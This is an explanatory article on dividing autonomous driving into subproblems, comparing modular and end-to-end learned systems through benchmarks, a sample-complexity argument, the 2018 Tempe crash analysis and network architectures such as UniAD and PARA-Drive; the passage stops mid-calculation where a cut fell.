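# The subproblems of autonomous driving, and whether learned systems solve them

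## The jobs involved in driving, and what it means to solve one

Autonomous driving is the operation of a road vehicle by hardware and software instead of a person. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines this work, the dynamic driving task, as everything that must be done in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, excluding the choice of destination and route. The standard lists six subtasks: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives the same list with timescales. Steering to stay within a lane happens over milliseconds, while choosing a lane or judging a gap in traffic takes seconds.

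Older automated cars had a separate component for each of these jobs. Many newer ones use a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path. The car still has to stay in its lane and give way, but nobody can remove the part of the network that does one of these jobs and test it separately.

In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required the system to drive without causing a collision and to detect and respond to whatever is relevant to the driving task. It set no numerical performance limits, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Someone still has to turn these requirements into measurable criteria, which is easier to do for one driving job at a time.

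### One junction, six jobs

Suppose a car is driving down a two-way town street towards a junction. There is a marked crossing just before the junction, and local law gives priority to anyone waiting there. A van ahead slows and stops short of the crossing. A pedestrian stands at the kerb, half hidden by the van.

The table divides the car's work into six jobs, or subproblems. The figures in the last column are examples of limits an engineer might set, not legal ones.

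| Job | Input | Output | A requirement someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Lane markings or road edges, and the car's position between them | Where across the road the car should be | No wheel touches a marking before the car stops |
| Scene understanding | Camera, radar and laser-ranging data, often a map | What is around the car, where it is, and what it means for driving | The pedestrian is in the description by the time the car is 40 metres from the crossing |
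| Prediction | Positions and movements of other road users | Their possible paths over the next few seconds, with probabilities | Of all pedestrians with a forecast 30 percent chance of stepping out, about 30 percent do |
| Coordination | The forecasts, and the car's own options | Who goes first: wait, proceed, or pass the van | Neither the van nor the pedestrian has to brake, swerve or step back |
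| Rule following | Signs, signals, markings and the law that applies here | Limits on what the plan may contain | The front bumper stays behind the line while anyone waits at the crossing or walks over it |
| Control | A planned path and speed | Steering, throttle and brake commands | The car stops within half a metre of the planned point |

Lane keeping and control both affect how the car steers, but one can fail while the other works. For example, a car can aim for the right place in the lane and miss it because the tyres slip. *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus, 2018) explains that a simple geometric model of the car is enough to follow a path at low speed, but that high speeds and sharp manoeuvres require a model that includes tyre forces.

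Scene understanding involves both detecting objects and working out what they mean for how the car should drive. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two roads with similar free space ahead. On a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, the car can use that space. The other road has a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, and classes are just ending. A child may run out from between parked vehicles, so even the legal speed may be too fast. The van at the junction poses a similar problem. "Van, stationary, 12 metres ahead" is a correct report whether the van is parked or has stopped for the pedestrian. Here it has stopped for the pedestrian, so the car should not respond as it would to a parked van.

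Prediction can offer only a range of possible futures, because only the pedestrian knows what they intend. The forecast also depends on what the car does, because a pedestrian who sees it slowing is more likely to step out. Ullrich and colleagues report that planners behave more aggressively when their forecasts assume others will respond to the car's own plan, and more passively when the forecasts ignore that plan. The job of coordination is to avoid being either too aggressive or too passive.

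One way to measure coordination is time to collision. For crossing paths, the European Commission regulation defines this as the car's distance from the other party's line of movement, divided by the car's speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) and 25 metres from a pedestrian's line of movement has a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. A test can require a minimum value.

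Following traffic rules is difficult because drivers sometimes have to break them. Schwarting and colleagues give the example of a driver who has to break a rule to get past an illegally parked vehicle, and describe planners that rank the rules and break only the lowest-ranked ones, for as short a time as possible. Crossing the centre line to pass a van may be reasonable if the van is parked, but if it has stopped for a pedestrian, the manoeuvre takes the car across the pedestrian's path. Even a planner that applies the traffic code perfectly would therefore make mistakes if the system misjudged why the van had stopped.

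### Where the list comes from

Engineers could have divided driving differently. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited set of simulator tests, scores five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and handling traffic signs. Lane keeping is not among them, and the pedestrian-crossing scenario counts towards both emergency braking and handling traffic signs. The SAE standard has a similar overlap, since its definition of steering control includes detecting the car's position relative to the lane boundaries, which is part of perception.

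Components can also depend on each other in loops. Better perception helps the car understand its situation, and that understanding helps guide where it looks. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that checking components one by one reaches its limits as these loops multiply, because a loop as a whole can produce bad behaviour even when every value passed between two components is within its permitted range.

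A modular pipeline gives each driving job to a separate part of the software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Perception converts sensor data into classified objects, drivable areas, and the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction uses these to forecast the next several seconds, planning picks a trajectory, and control produces the steering, throttle and brake commands. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, had around thirty modules. At the junction, an engineer can halt such a pipeline after perception and check whether the pedestrian is in the list of objects. However, later modules get only what the list contains. If perception passes on just a box labelled "pedestrian", they can't take into account where the pedestrian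 is looking. Ullrich and colleagues still describe modular designs as predominant, though with more and more learned components.

Engineers train the parts of an end-to-end system together for the final driving output. The system's policy is the learned function from sensing to a steering command or planned path. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes an early example, ALVINN (1989), as a three-layer network that took in a coarse camera image and laser range data and put out a steering direction. The term "end-to-end" has since widened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that many current systems still compute object positions, maps and forecasts on the way to a plan, and count as end-to-end because training couples those results to the final driving behaviour. An auxiliary output is a result of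 this kind that a network learns to report alongside its plan. Such an output might place a pedestrian at the kerb 14 metres away without showing whether the plan used that information.

End-to-end training does not require a policy to divide the work as the table does. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network can learn to slow down at the reflection without representing a car in a particular place. This is an advantage over a pipeline that passes on only bounding boxes, but it also means that the policy's internal representations may not match any list of jobs.

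### Training and testing a policy

Most end-to-end policies learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert, usually a human driver or a program with privileged access to a simulator, and train the network to match the expert's action at each recorded moment. The method works well for simple tasks such as lane following. Its best-known weakness is distribution shift, which occurs when the policy's own driving leads it into situations that are missing from the recordings. If the expert always kept near the middle of the lane, the network has no example of getting back from the edge, so a small error can lead to a larger one. Recordings are also unbalanced. Jia and colleagues note that about three quarters of the validation frames in nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, require only continuing straight ahead.

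Reinforcement learning doesn't need expert demonstrations. The policy acts, generally in a simulator, and training strengthens behaviour that raises a numerical reward. According to Kapse, typical rewards add points for progress towards the goal and subtract them for collisions. The policy learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, but it needs a great deal of practice, so some engineers start with imitation and then refine the policy with reinforcement learning. Neither method specifies a reason for the action. At the junction, a car that stops because of the van gets the same collision penalty, zero, as one that stops because of the pedestrian.

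Tests divide similarly into open-loop and closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the tester feeds the policy a recording and measures how far its planned path lies from the recorded one, commonly as an average distance in metres, without the plan ever moving the car. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, so braking late at one moment leaves it too close to the van ahead at the next.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems differently. Jia and colleagues ran several policies through 220 short routes in CARLA, an open driving simulator, with one traffic scenario on each route. The policy with the smallest open-loop error, 0.73 metres, completed 9.5 percent of the routes without failure. Another had an error of 1.01 metres and completed 30.7 percent, though it had also learned from the internal features of the expert that produced the training data. These are 2024 systems, and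 the order of their scores matters more here than the level. Open-loop error did distinguish one very bad policy from the rest, but it was a poor guide to which of the others drove best.

The success rate is the share of routes completed in time and without a traffic violation. The driving score gives partial credit. It multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty for infractions, then averages the results over all routes. The version Jia and colleagues used multiplies the penalties together, with a factor of 0.7 for each red light run. A car that covers 90 percent of a route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 after running one red light and 44.1 after running two.

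Entrants in CARLA's public ranking found a way to profit from that formula. As CARLA explained when it changed the rule in March 2025, they stopped their cars partway, because driving on risked losing more than it could gain. Under the current rule, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.40 for a red light, 0.25 for a stop sign. Suppose a car runs one red light in every fifth of a route. Under the old formula it scores 20.6 by stopping at 60 percent and 16.8 by finishing; under the new one, 27.3 and 33.3. Stopping no longer pays. But a car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, as does a car that drives faultlessly for half the route and then gets stuck. A driving score compares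 whole systems reasonably well and says very little about any one job.

Every result also applies only under particular conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which it is meant to drive. Missing a pedestrian in heavy snow is a failure of scene understanding if the domain includes such weather, but otherwise the failure is that the system was driving in it at all.

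### Behaviour, information and use

Suppose the car stops behind the van and waits until the pedestrian has crossed. Whether it has solved scene understanding depends on which of three questions we ask.

- **Behaviour:** does what the car does meet the requirement? Here it does, and a log of positions and speeds is enough to settle the matter.
- **Information:** do the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, contain the fact that a pedestrian is at the kerb? Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations.
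- **Use:** does that information determine the action? To find out, someone has to intervene, for instance by removing the pedestrian from the image and comparing the plans.

The answers can differ, because the car may have stopped for the van without detecting the pedestrian. In that case its behaviour was correct, but it would drive over the crossing if the van were gone. "Stop behind stationary vehicles" is then a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right action in the training data without solving the subproblem.

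Or a probe may find the pedestrian in the activations even though the pedestrian doesn't affect the plan. Removing the pedestrian while the van is still there would not reveal this, because the car would stop for the van anyway. The test has to remove the van first, then compare the plans with and without the pedestrian. If the car drives on in both cases, the information was in the activations but didn't affect the plan.

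In the opposite failure, the network detects a pedestrian stepping out and the car brakes for that reason, but on a wet road it stops a metre past the line. The system has the right information and uses it, but the car still behaves incorrectly. Fixing this requires better prediction or control, and more training images of pedestrians would not help.

There are far more combinations of vans, pedestrians, weather and road layouts than anyone can stage, so closed-loop tests are unlikely to make the other questions unnecessary, even though only behaviour matters to the person on the crossing. A test without the van would have exposed the shortcut, but only if somebody had thought to run it. Evidence about what information a network holds and uses helps in judging whether good behaviour will carry over to untested scenes. This evidence needs careful interpretation, because when a probe finds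 no pedestrian, the network may have failed to detect one, or it may store something like "be ready to stop near this kerb" and drive perfectly well on that.

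## Why dividing the task makes safety easier to show, and where the argument fails

A tester can count the failures in a random sample of driving instead of staging every possible scene, but the sample may have to be enormous. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, argued that the sample's size depends on how engineers build the system. It concluded that an undivided system can need exponentially more examples than one built from parts that each have a clear meaning, such as a vehicle detector.

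### How many examples a test needs

Let ε be the highest acceptable failure rate. In standard learning theory, training a system to that rate takes about VC/ε examples, where VC, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of candidate systems is. That is a worst-case figure, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the easier task of deciding whether a finished system fails at a rate of at most ε or at least 2ε.

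A system that fails at a rate of 2ε produces one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples, the tester will probably see no failures whether the system is good or bad, so validation takes on the order of 1/ε examples. For a failure rate of one in a billion, that means hundreds of millions of examples, and training is likely to take many more.

The way round this starts from failures that need several things to go wrong at once. Suppose one module detects vehicles anywhere in the image, and another responds only to those in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. Write z₁ for "the detector misses a vehicle" and z₂ for "a vehicle is in a dangerous position". Then

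P[failure] = P[z₂] × P[z₁ | z₂]

where the bar means "given". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua now assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than a vehicle in general. Dangerous vehicles are close and so easier to detect, they argue, and the odd types that confuse a detector are more often at the side of the road than directly in front. On that assumption P[failure] is at most P[z₂] × P[z₁], and a tester can estimate the two factors separately.

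The general version allows some dependence. A fault z₁ is *c-approximately independent* of z₂ if

P[z₁ | z₂] ≤ c × P[z₁]

With c = 1.1, the presence of z₂ makes z₁ at most 10 percent more likely than usual. If a failure g requires T faults at once, and each is c-approximately independent of the ones before it, then

P[g] ≤ cᵀ × P[z₁] × P[z₂] × … × P[z_T]

In the paper's example, three faults each have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and c is 1.1. The bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸.

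Dividing the task greatly reduces the data needed. By their formula, a tester who sees none of the three faults in about 16.4 million independent examples can be 95 percent confident that each has a rate below 10⁻⁶. Validating the combined rate directly would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ examples. If each example were one camera frame and the car recorded ten a second, collecting them would take 19 days of driving in the first case and 2.4 billion years in the second. Both figures are too low because consecutive frames are nearly identical, but the large gap between them remains if the assumption about c holds.

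### When faults are not independent

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a vehicle once in a million examples. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it once in a trillion. But if the camera misses 10 percent of the vehicles that the radar misses, they fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷, or once in ten million, and c is 100,000. Heavy spray can cause this kind of dependence by degrading both sensors, and so can gaps in the training data, since engineers may have trained both detectors on recordings with the same gaps.

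To measure c, a tester needs examples in which the radar has already failed, and those occur once in a million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the camera misses fewer than 10 percent of them takes about 30 radar failures with no camera failure, and therefore about 30 million examples. That result supports a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁷, but so does simply observing no joint failure in 30 million examples. Supporting a rate of 10⁻¹² takes about three trillion examples either way, so measuring independence does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

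The method saves data only if there is other evidence for independence, such as the physics of the sensors or the use of separate training data. Some of the assumptions are easy to test. A vehicle in a dangerous position is an ordinary situation, so a tester can park a few hundred different vehicles in front of the car and count the misses. Joint sensor failures are harder to produce. Switching the radar off doesn't help, because it doesn't recreate whatever might have disabled both sensors.

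### Parts in series

Failure rates can be multiplied only for parts that back each other up. At the crossing described earlier, the car may hit the pedestrian if perception misses them, prediction wrongly expects them to stand still, the planner picks a bad path, or the brakes respond late. If each of these four parts has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the total failure rate can be as high as 4 × 10⁻⁶. Most boundaries in a modular pipeline are between parts that don't back each other up.

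The lemma that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give for a whole system has the same form. If g₁ to g_k are the failures of its k modules, then

P[system fails] ≤ 2 × (P[g₁] + … + P[g_k]) + P[system fails | every module works]

provided that all the modules work at the same time in at least half of all cases. The tiny products can appear only inside the individual P[g] terms, when a module fails only if several faults coincide. So the savings come from redundancy. Dividing the system helps because it lets engineers name and count the faults that have to coincide, but an undivided network with a separate emergency brake also has two faults to multiply, which is one reason for the contracts and runtime checks that a later section describes.

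The last term covers failures that happen while every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat these as beyond anyone's control, give a sudden tyre explosion as their example, and assume that their probability is close enough to zero. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument, because modules can all meet their specifications and still cause a crash if the specifications don't fit together. Testing the modules one at a time can't show how often that happens. Driving the complete system could, but it would again require about 1/ε examples.

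### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done. The software was a modular pipeline, and its planner changed the car's course or speed if an object's predicted path crossed the car's.

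The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of driving along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, though the software could project their movement for as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started the prediction again. The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

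| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
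| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software had a position for her during most of the last 5.6 seconds, and those positions moved steadily across the road. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a cyclist would. Based on the speeds in the timeline, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking immediately, it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's own braking limits.

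At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, but by then only braking beyond those limits could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before the software responded, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the pause the software still couldn't avoid the crash, so, as designed, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking at full force. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour just before it hit her.

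The software reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, but whether every module worked depends on how one writes the requirements. If perception has to classify every pedestrian correctly, it failed, and the crash belongs in the sum over modules. If it only has to detect and locate every object, it did so seconds before the impact. The rules that discarded the earlier positions and held back the brakes worked as Uber had designed them, so testing either against its specification would have found no fault. At least part of this crash therefore belongs in the term that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set close to zero. The hazard was also a known one. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from a crosswalk.

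The Tempe crash is also a counterexample to the assumption about dangerous positions, as it applies to pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Crossing there both put her in danger and made her harder to classify.

The crash gives more support to the argument for redundancy. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that system on. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though Volvo assumed ideal sensors. Uber had switched the system off because its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each set was likely to misread the other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.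 The two systems were therefore not independent. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

The other backup was the person in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show. The software's design only partly explains the crash. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency about automation, as well as the pedestrian's impairment and weak state oversight.

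Because the system was modular, investigators could find the rule that erased the pedestrian's history, and engineers could replace it. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of the software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version also included other changes, so the rerun can't show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

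### What gets lost between modules

Uber's software threw away useful information when one module passed an object to the next. Advocates of end-to-end training say that hand-designed interfaces always lose some information this way. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street the car should slow down, because a child may follow. On a motorway, hitting the ball may be less risky than braking sharply. A modular system can handle both cases only if engineers have added "ball" to the list of detectable objects and set a different penalty for hitting it in each setting. Few engineers will think of all the many cases like this.

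Modules also tend to discard uncertainty when they pass on their results. A detector may assign 55 percent confidence to one object and 99 percent to another, but if it passes on only their bounding boxes, the planner has to treat both detections as equally certain.

Engineers usually train and score a detector on average precision, which summarises how many objects it finds and how many of its detections are false. Tampuu and colleagues point out that this measure gives every object the same weight, although a nearby cyclist matters far more than a distant parked car. A detector can therefore improve its score while getting worse at the objects that matter. Guan and colleagues describe detection metrics as only weakly related to planning, and add that prediction modules may produce forecasts that planners can't use effectively. End-to-end training is meant to remove this mismatch between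 what modules learn and what planners need. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that it can also save labour, since engineers don't have to label intermediate results such as the past tracks of other vehicles.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) offers some evidence of how much these losses matter in practice. Its experiments used five learned planners that receive exact positions, lanes, signals and speed limits from the CARLA simulator. For one of them, the original interface described every lane by the same number of points. Many lanes in the test were over 100 metres long, which left few points near the car. Cropping the lanes to the car's surroundings before placing the points raised that planner's driving score from 37.80 to 58.78, with no change to the planner's design.

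Another experiment gave the five planners a front-camera image in addition to the exact scene. The image should help if lists of objects leave out something important. In CARLA, four of the five planners scored slightly worse with the image. On NAVSIM, a test built from recordings of real streets, three improved, by 0.85, 1.61 and 6.88 points out of 100, and two got slightly worse. Real scenes may contain useful details that simulated ones lack, such as where a pedestrian is looking. Still, most of the gains were small, and the planner with the lowest score improved the most.

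Discarding information can even help. VAD, an end-to-end network that plans from cameras, originally gave its planner every object and map element it had tentatively detected. When the researchers removed detections with a confidence below 50 percent, the driving score of one version rose from 51.42 to 56.38. Presumably the planner had not learned to ignore the doubtful ones. So losing information at interfaces is a real problem, but how serious it is depends on the interface, and a network that receives everything doesn't necessarily use it well.

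### Comparisons on the same task

In October 2026, Kapse still described direct comparisons of modular and end-to-end driving as a gap in the research. Most existing studies compare how well the two designs drive, not how easy they are to validate. The failure rates they report are very high. UniAD, an end-to-end network from 2023, crashes in two thirds of the scenarios in one current simulator, and a few hundred runs are enough to measure that. Nobody has compared the two designs at a failure rate of one in a million. The nearest thing to evidence on that scale comes from fleets on public roads, which a later section covers.

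The cleanest comparisons change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) does this with UniAD, which computes objects, forecasts and drivable areas before it plans. Look froze those earlier stages and tested sixteen hand-written textbook methods in place of the planner. The tests ran closed-loop in HUGSIM, which turns recordings of real drives into camera images and inserts other cars. HUGSIM's score, from 0 to 100, is route completion multiplied by the average of scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort.

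UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners did better and seven did worse, although Look had not tuned any of them for this simulator. The best scored 41.8. It first searches for a path that the car can physically steer and then optimises the movement along it. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car in the way, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the textbook planner in 13. But the planner comes after the forecast in the series, and a better planner can't make up for a wrong forecast. Against cars that steered at the vehicle there was no gain, because the textbook planner relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not anticipate the turn.

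Look also used the exchange to judge whether perception or planning caused the crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so either part could be at fault. Even the 31 are uncertain, because the two cars soon follow different paths and their cameras record different images. UniAD's perception was good enough for the route the textbook planner completed, but it may still have made a mistake on the route that ended in a crash. Look's results also come from a single end-to-end model, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scores 44.9 on the same scenarios.

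*Bench2Drive-Plan* exchanged the inputs instead. It took PLUTO, a learned planner that normally receives the exact scene, and VAD, and ran each with both kinds of input on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. These are the driving scores:

| Planner | Exact scene from the simulator | Learned perception from cameras |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.74 | 61.37 |
| VAD | 48.76 | 44.31 |

Perfect perception raised scores by only three to five points, while changing the planner made a difference of 16 or 17. VAD's score rose from 44.31 to 56.38 after changes to how its planner represents its path, how much weight training gives to planning, and which detections the planner uses. The best end-to-end systems in the study, SimLingo and HiP-AD, scored 85.07 and 86.77 using only cameras, well ahead of every planner that received the exact scene. But PLUTO's score with perfect information is not a modular car's score,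 because no real car gets its scene from a simulator. The experiment shows how much imperfect perception lowers these two planners' scores, and most of their failures evidently have other causes.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), also based on CARLA, tested a different set of systems and got different results. Over whole maps, three planners that used the simulator's own data scored between 72.0 and 75.1, while the best sensor-based system, TF++, scored 53.6. Yet TF++ came first in several kinds of short scenario, including traffic negotiation. The planners differed as well as the inputs, so the roughly 20-point gap is weak evidence of how much perfect perception helps.

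One entry in that study combined a learned motion forecaster with a separate controller. It completed a relatively large share of its routes but scored only 30.4 on the short scenarios, because it kept breaking traffic rules that its controller did not fully encode. Testing the forecaster and the controller separately would not have revealed this problem, because neither was designed to fully enforce those rules.

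Comparisons of complete systems are scarcer and cruder. *ETA* (2025) reports that modular and hybrid entries trailed end-to-end ones in the second version of CARLA's public ranking, but there were few entries and all scored extremely low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four end-to-end systems in short, focused CARLA scenarios and compared them with earlier results for four modular systems tested by the same method. The modular systems did better overall at junctions with traffic lights, but scores varied so much within each type that a system's type was a poor predictor of its score.

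## How end-to-end networks carry out the jobs

One reason a system's type predicts its score so poorly may be that "end-to-end" covers very different networks. Some turn images directly into a path. Others also detect road users, draw a map and forecast movements, and some write a few sentences of text first. To check one job, such as detecting the pedestrian at the crossing, an engineer needs to be able to read its result somewhere in the network and to know whether the path depends on that result.

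### From images straight to a path

The most direct design turns camera images into a steering and pedal command. CIL, a network from 2018, mapped front-camera images to controls this way, according to *DriveTransformer* (2025). PilotNet, a lane-following network covered in the next section, does the same. The early layers turn pixels into features, which are lists of numbers, and the last layers turn the features into a command. CIL also takes a navigation instruction. Guan and colleagues point out that the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on whether the car should turn or go straight.

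Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. In imitation learning, the loss is the difference between the network's command and the expert's, so detecting a pedestrian doesn't reduce the loss further if the car already brakes as the expert did.

CILRS, the successor to CIL, was also trained to estimate the car's own speed. This was meant to reduce the inertia problem, in which a network can learn to keep the car stopped once it has stopped, because a stationary car in the recordings is usually still stationary a moment later.

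*GGDriver* (2026) describes newer planners trained with other kinds of loss. LAW learns by predicting its own future features instead of using labels for objects and lanes. Hydra-MDP scores every path in a fixed set, and training compares its scores with those from hand-written rules. Scoring paths this way could separate two reasons for stopping that imitation does not distinguish. A recording shows only that the driver stopped behind the van, but a candidate path that goes around the van and hits the pedestrian gets a low score because of the pedestrian.

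In a purely direct network, everything that affects the path has to pass through the same layers, but no layer has an output labelled "pedestrian". An engineer can't read off whether the network has detected a pedestrian, but can investigate by changing the image and comparing the resulting paths, or by training a probe on the features.

### UniAD and shared features

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, the network whose planner Look replaced. UniAD carries out detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in six steps.

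1. An encoder combines the images from six cameras into a bird's-eye-view grid, a top-down array of 200 by 200 cells. Each cell is about half a metre across and holds 256 numbers.
2. The tracking module starts with a set of queries, each of which is also a list of 256 numbers. Through an operation known as attention, each query collects information from the grid cells that match it best. One query may come to represent the pedestrian, and the module converts it into a position, size, speed and class. An extra query represents the car itself.
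3. The mapping module uses other queries to find lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
4. The motion module exchanges information among the road users' queries and the map queries. It outputs six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. The car's own query takes part in this exchange.
5. The occupancy module predicts which cells will be occupied over the next two seconds, and by whom.
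6. The planner combines the car's query with a command to turn left, turn right or keep forward. It then collects more information from the grid and outputs six points that cover the next three seconds.

Before the car would follow this path, UniAD adjusts it to avoid predicted obstacles. If τ̂ is the planner's path and Oₜ the predicted occupancy at time t, the final path τ is the one that minimises

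‖τ − τ̂‖² + 5 × Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

where D is a penalty that grows as the path gets closer to occupied cells. The first term keeps the new path near the original one.

Hu and colleagues trained the network in two stages, with these losses:

L₁ = L_track + L_map

L₂ = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan

The first four terms of L₂ reward correct tracks, maps, forecasts and occupancy. L_plan rewards staying close to the human driver's path and penalises overlap with other road users, with smaller penalties for near misses.

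Hu and colleagues trained only part of the network jointly. To save memory, they froze the image encoder and the layers that build the grid during the second stage of training, so the planning loss never changed how the network builds the grid. The planner learned to use features that earlier training had shaped for detection, tracking and mapping.

An engineer can inspect UniAD's tracks, map, forecasts and occupancy, but a vehicle such as the van can affect the planned path in several ways. Its query exchanges information with the car's query in the motion module, the planner can pick it up directly from the grid, bypassing the tracker, and the final adjustment can move the path away from the cells it occupies.

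Hu and colleagues show a scene in which this bypass may have helped. The tracker at first missed a car approaching a junction at high speed, and it missed a stationary car in both of the frames shown. The planner's attention was still strong at both cars' positions. They present this as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable, although strong attention doesn't prove that either car affected the planned path. An engineer who looked only at the tracker's output could wrongly conclude that the planner had no information about those cars.

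Hu and colleagues also measured whether the extra jobs improved planning. In an open-loop test on nuScenes, the full network had a collision rate of 0.43 percent, compared with 0.77 percent for a version trained only to plan. A version that performed all the jobs with separate output layers, none of which fed into another, had a rate of 0.94 percent, so the connections between modules seemed to matter more than the number of jobs.

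The measure was unreliable, however. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) found that it ignored the direction the car was facing and used a coarse grid. It counted collisions for 0.38 percent of the paths that human drivers had actually taken. The paper also found that UniAD's final adjustment often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects. Removing the adjustment lowered the collision rate on the paper's corrected measure from 0.40 to 0.16 percent.

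### Why the path can ignore a correct output

PARA-Drive, which Weng and colleagues developed at NVIDIA's research division, is similar to UniAD but simpler. Its planner takes in only the grid and information about the car itself. The mapping, motion and occupancy modules use the same grid in parallel with the planner but pass nothing to it, so even a perfect forecast of the pedestrian's movement would not change the planned path. Engineers can switch off all three modules while the car is driving without changing the path, and doing so makes the network 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

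Yet training with these modules does improve the planner, because their losses shape the grid that it uses. Weng and colleagues removed one module at a time from training and measured the open-loop results:

| Removed from training | Collision rate (%) | Average path error (m) | Points outside the human driver's lane (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mapping | 0.16 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
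| Occupancy | 0.64 | 0.82 | 4.43 |
| Motion | 0.60 | 0.86 | 4.49 |

Leaving out mapping harmed lane keeping but not the other two measures, so an auxiliary output can help with one job without helping with driving in general. The benefit can also be small. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) trained another network, TransFuser, with and without auxiliary perception tasks. Its planning score was 83.6 with them and 82.6 without.

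A small calculation shows why auxiliary losses can't guarantee that the planner uses what they teach. Let v be 1 if the van has stopped ahead and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if the pedestrian is waiting. Suppose the planner sets the braking level, from 0 to 1, as

b = w_v × v + w_p × p

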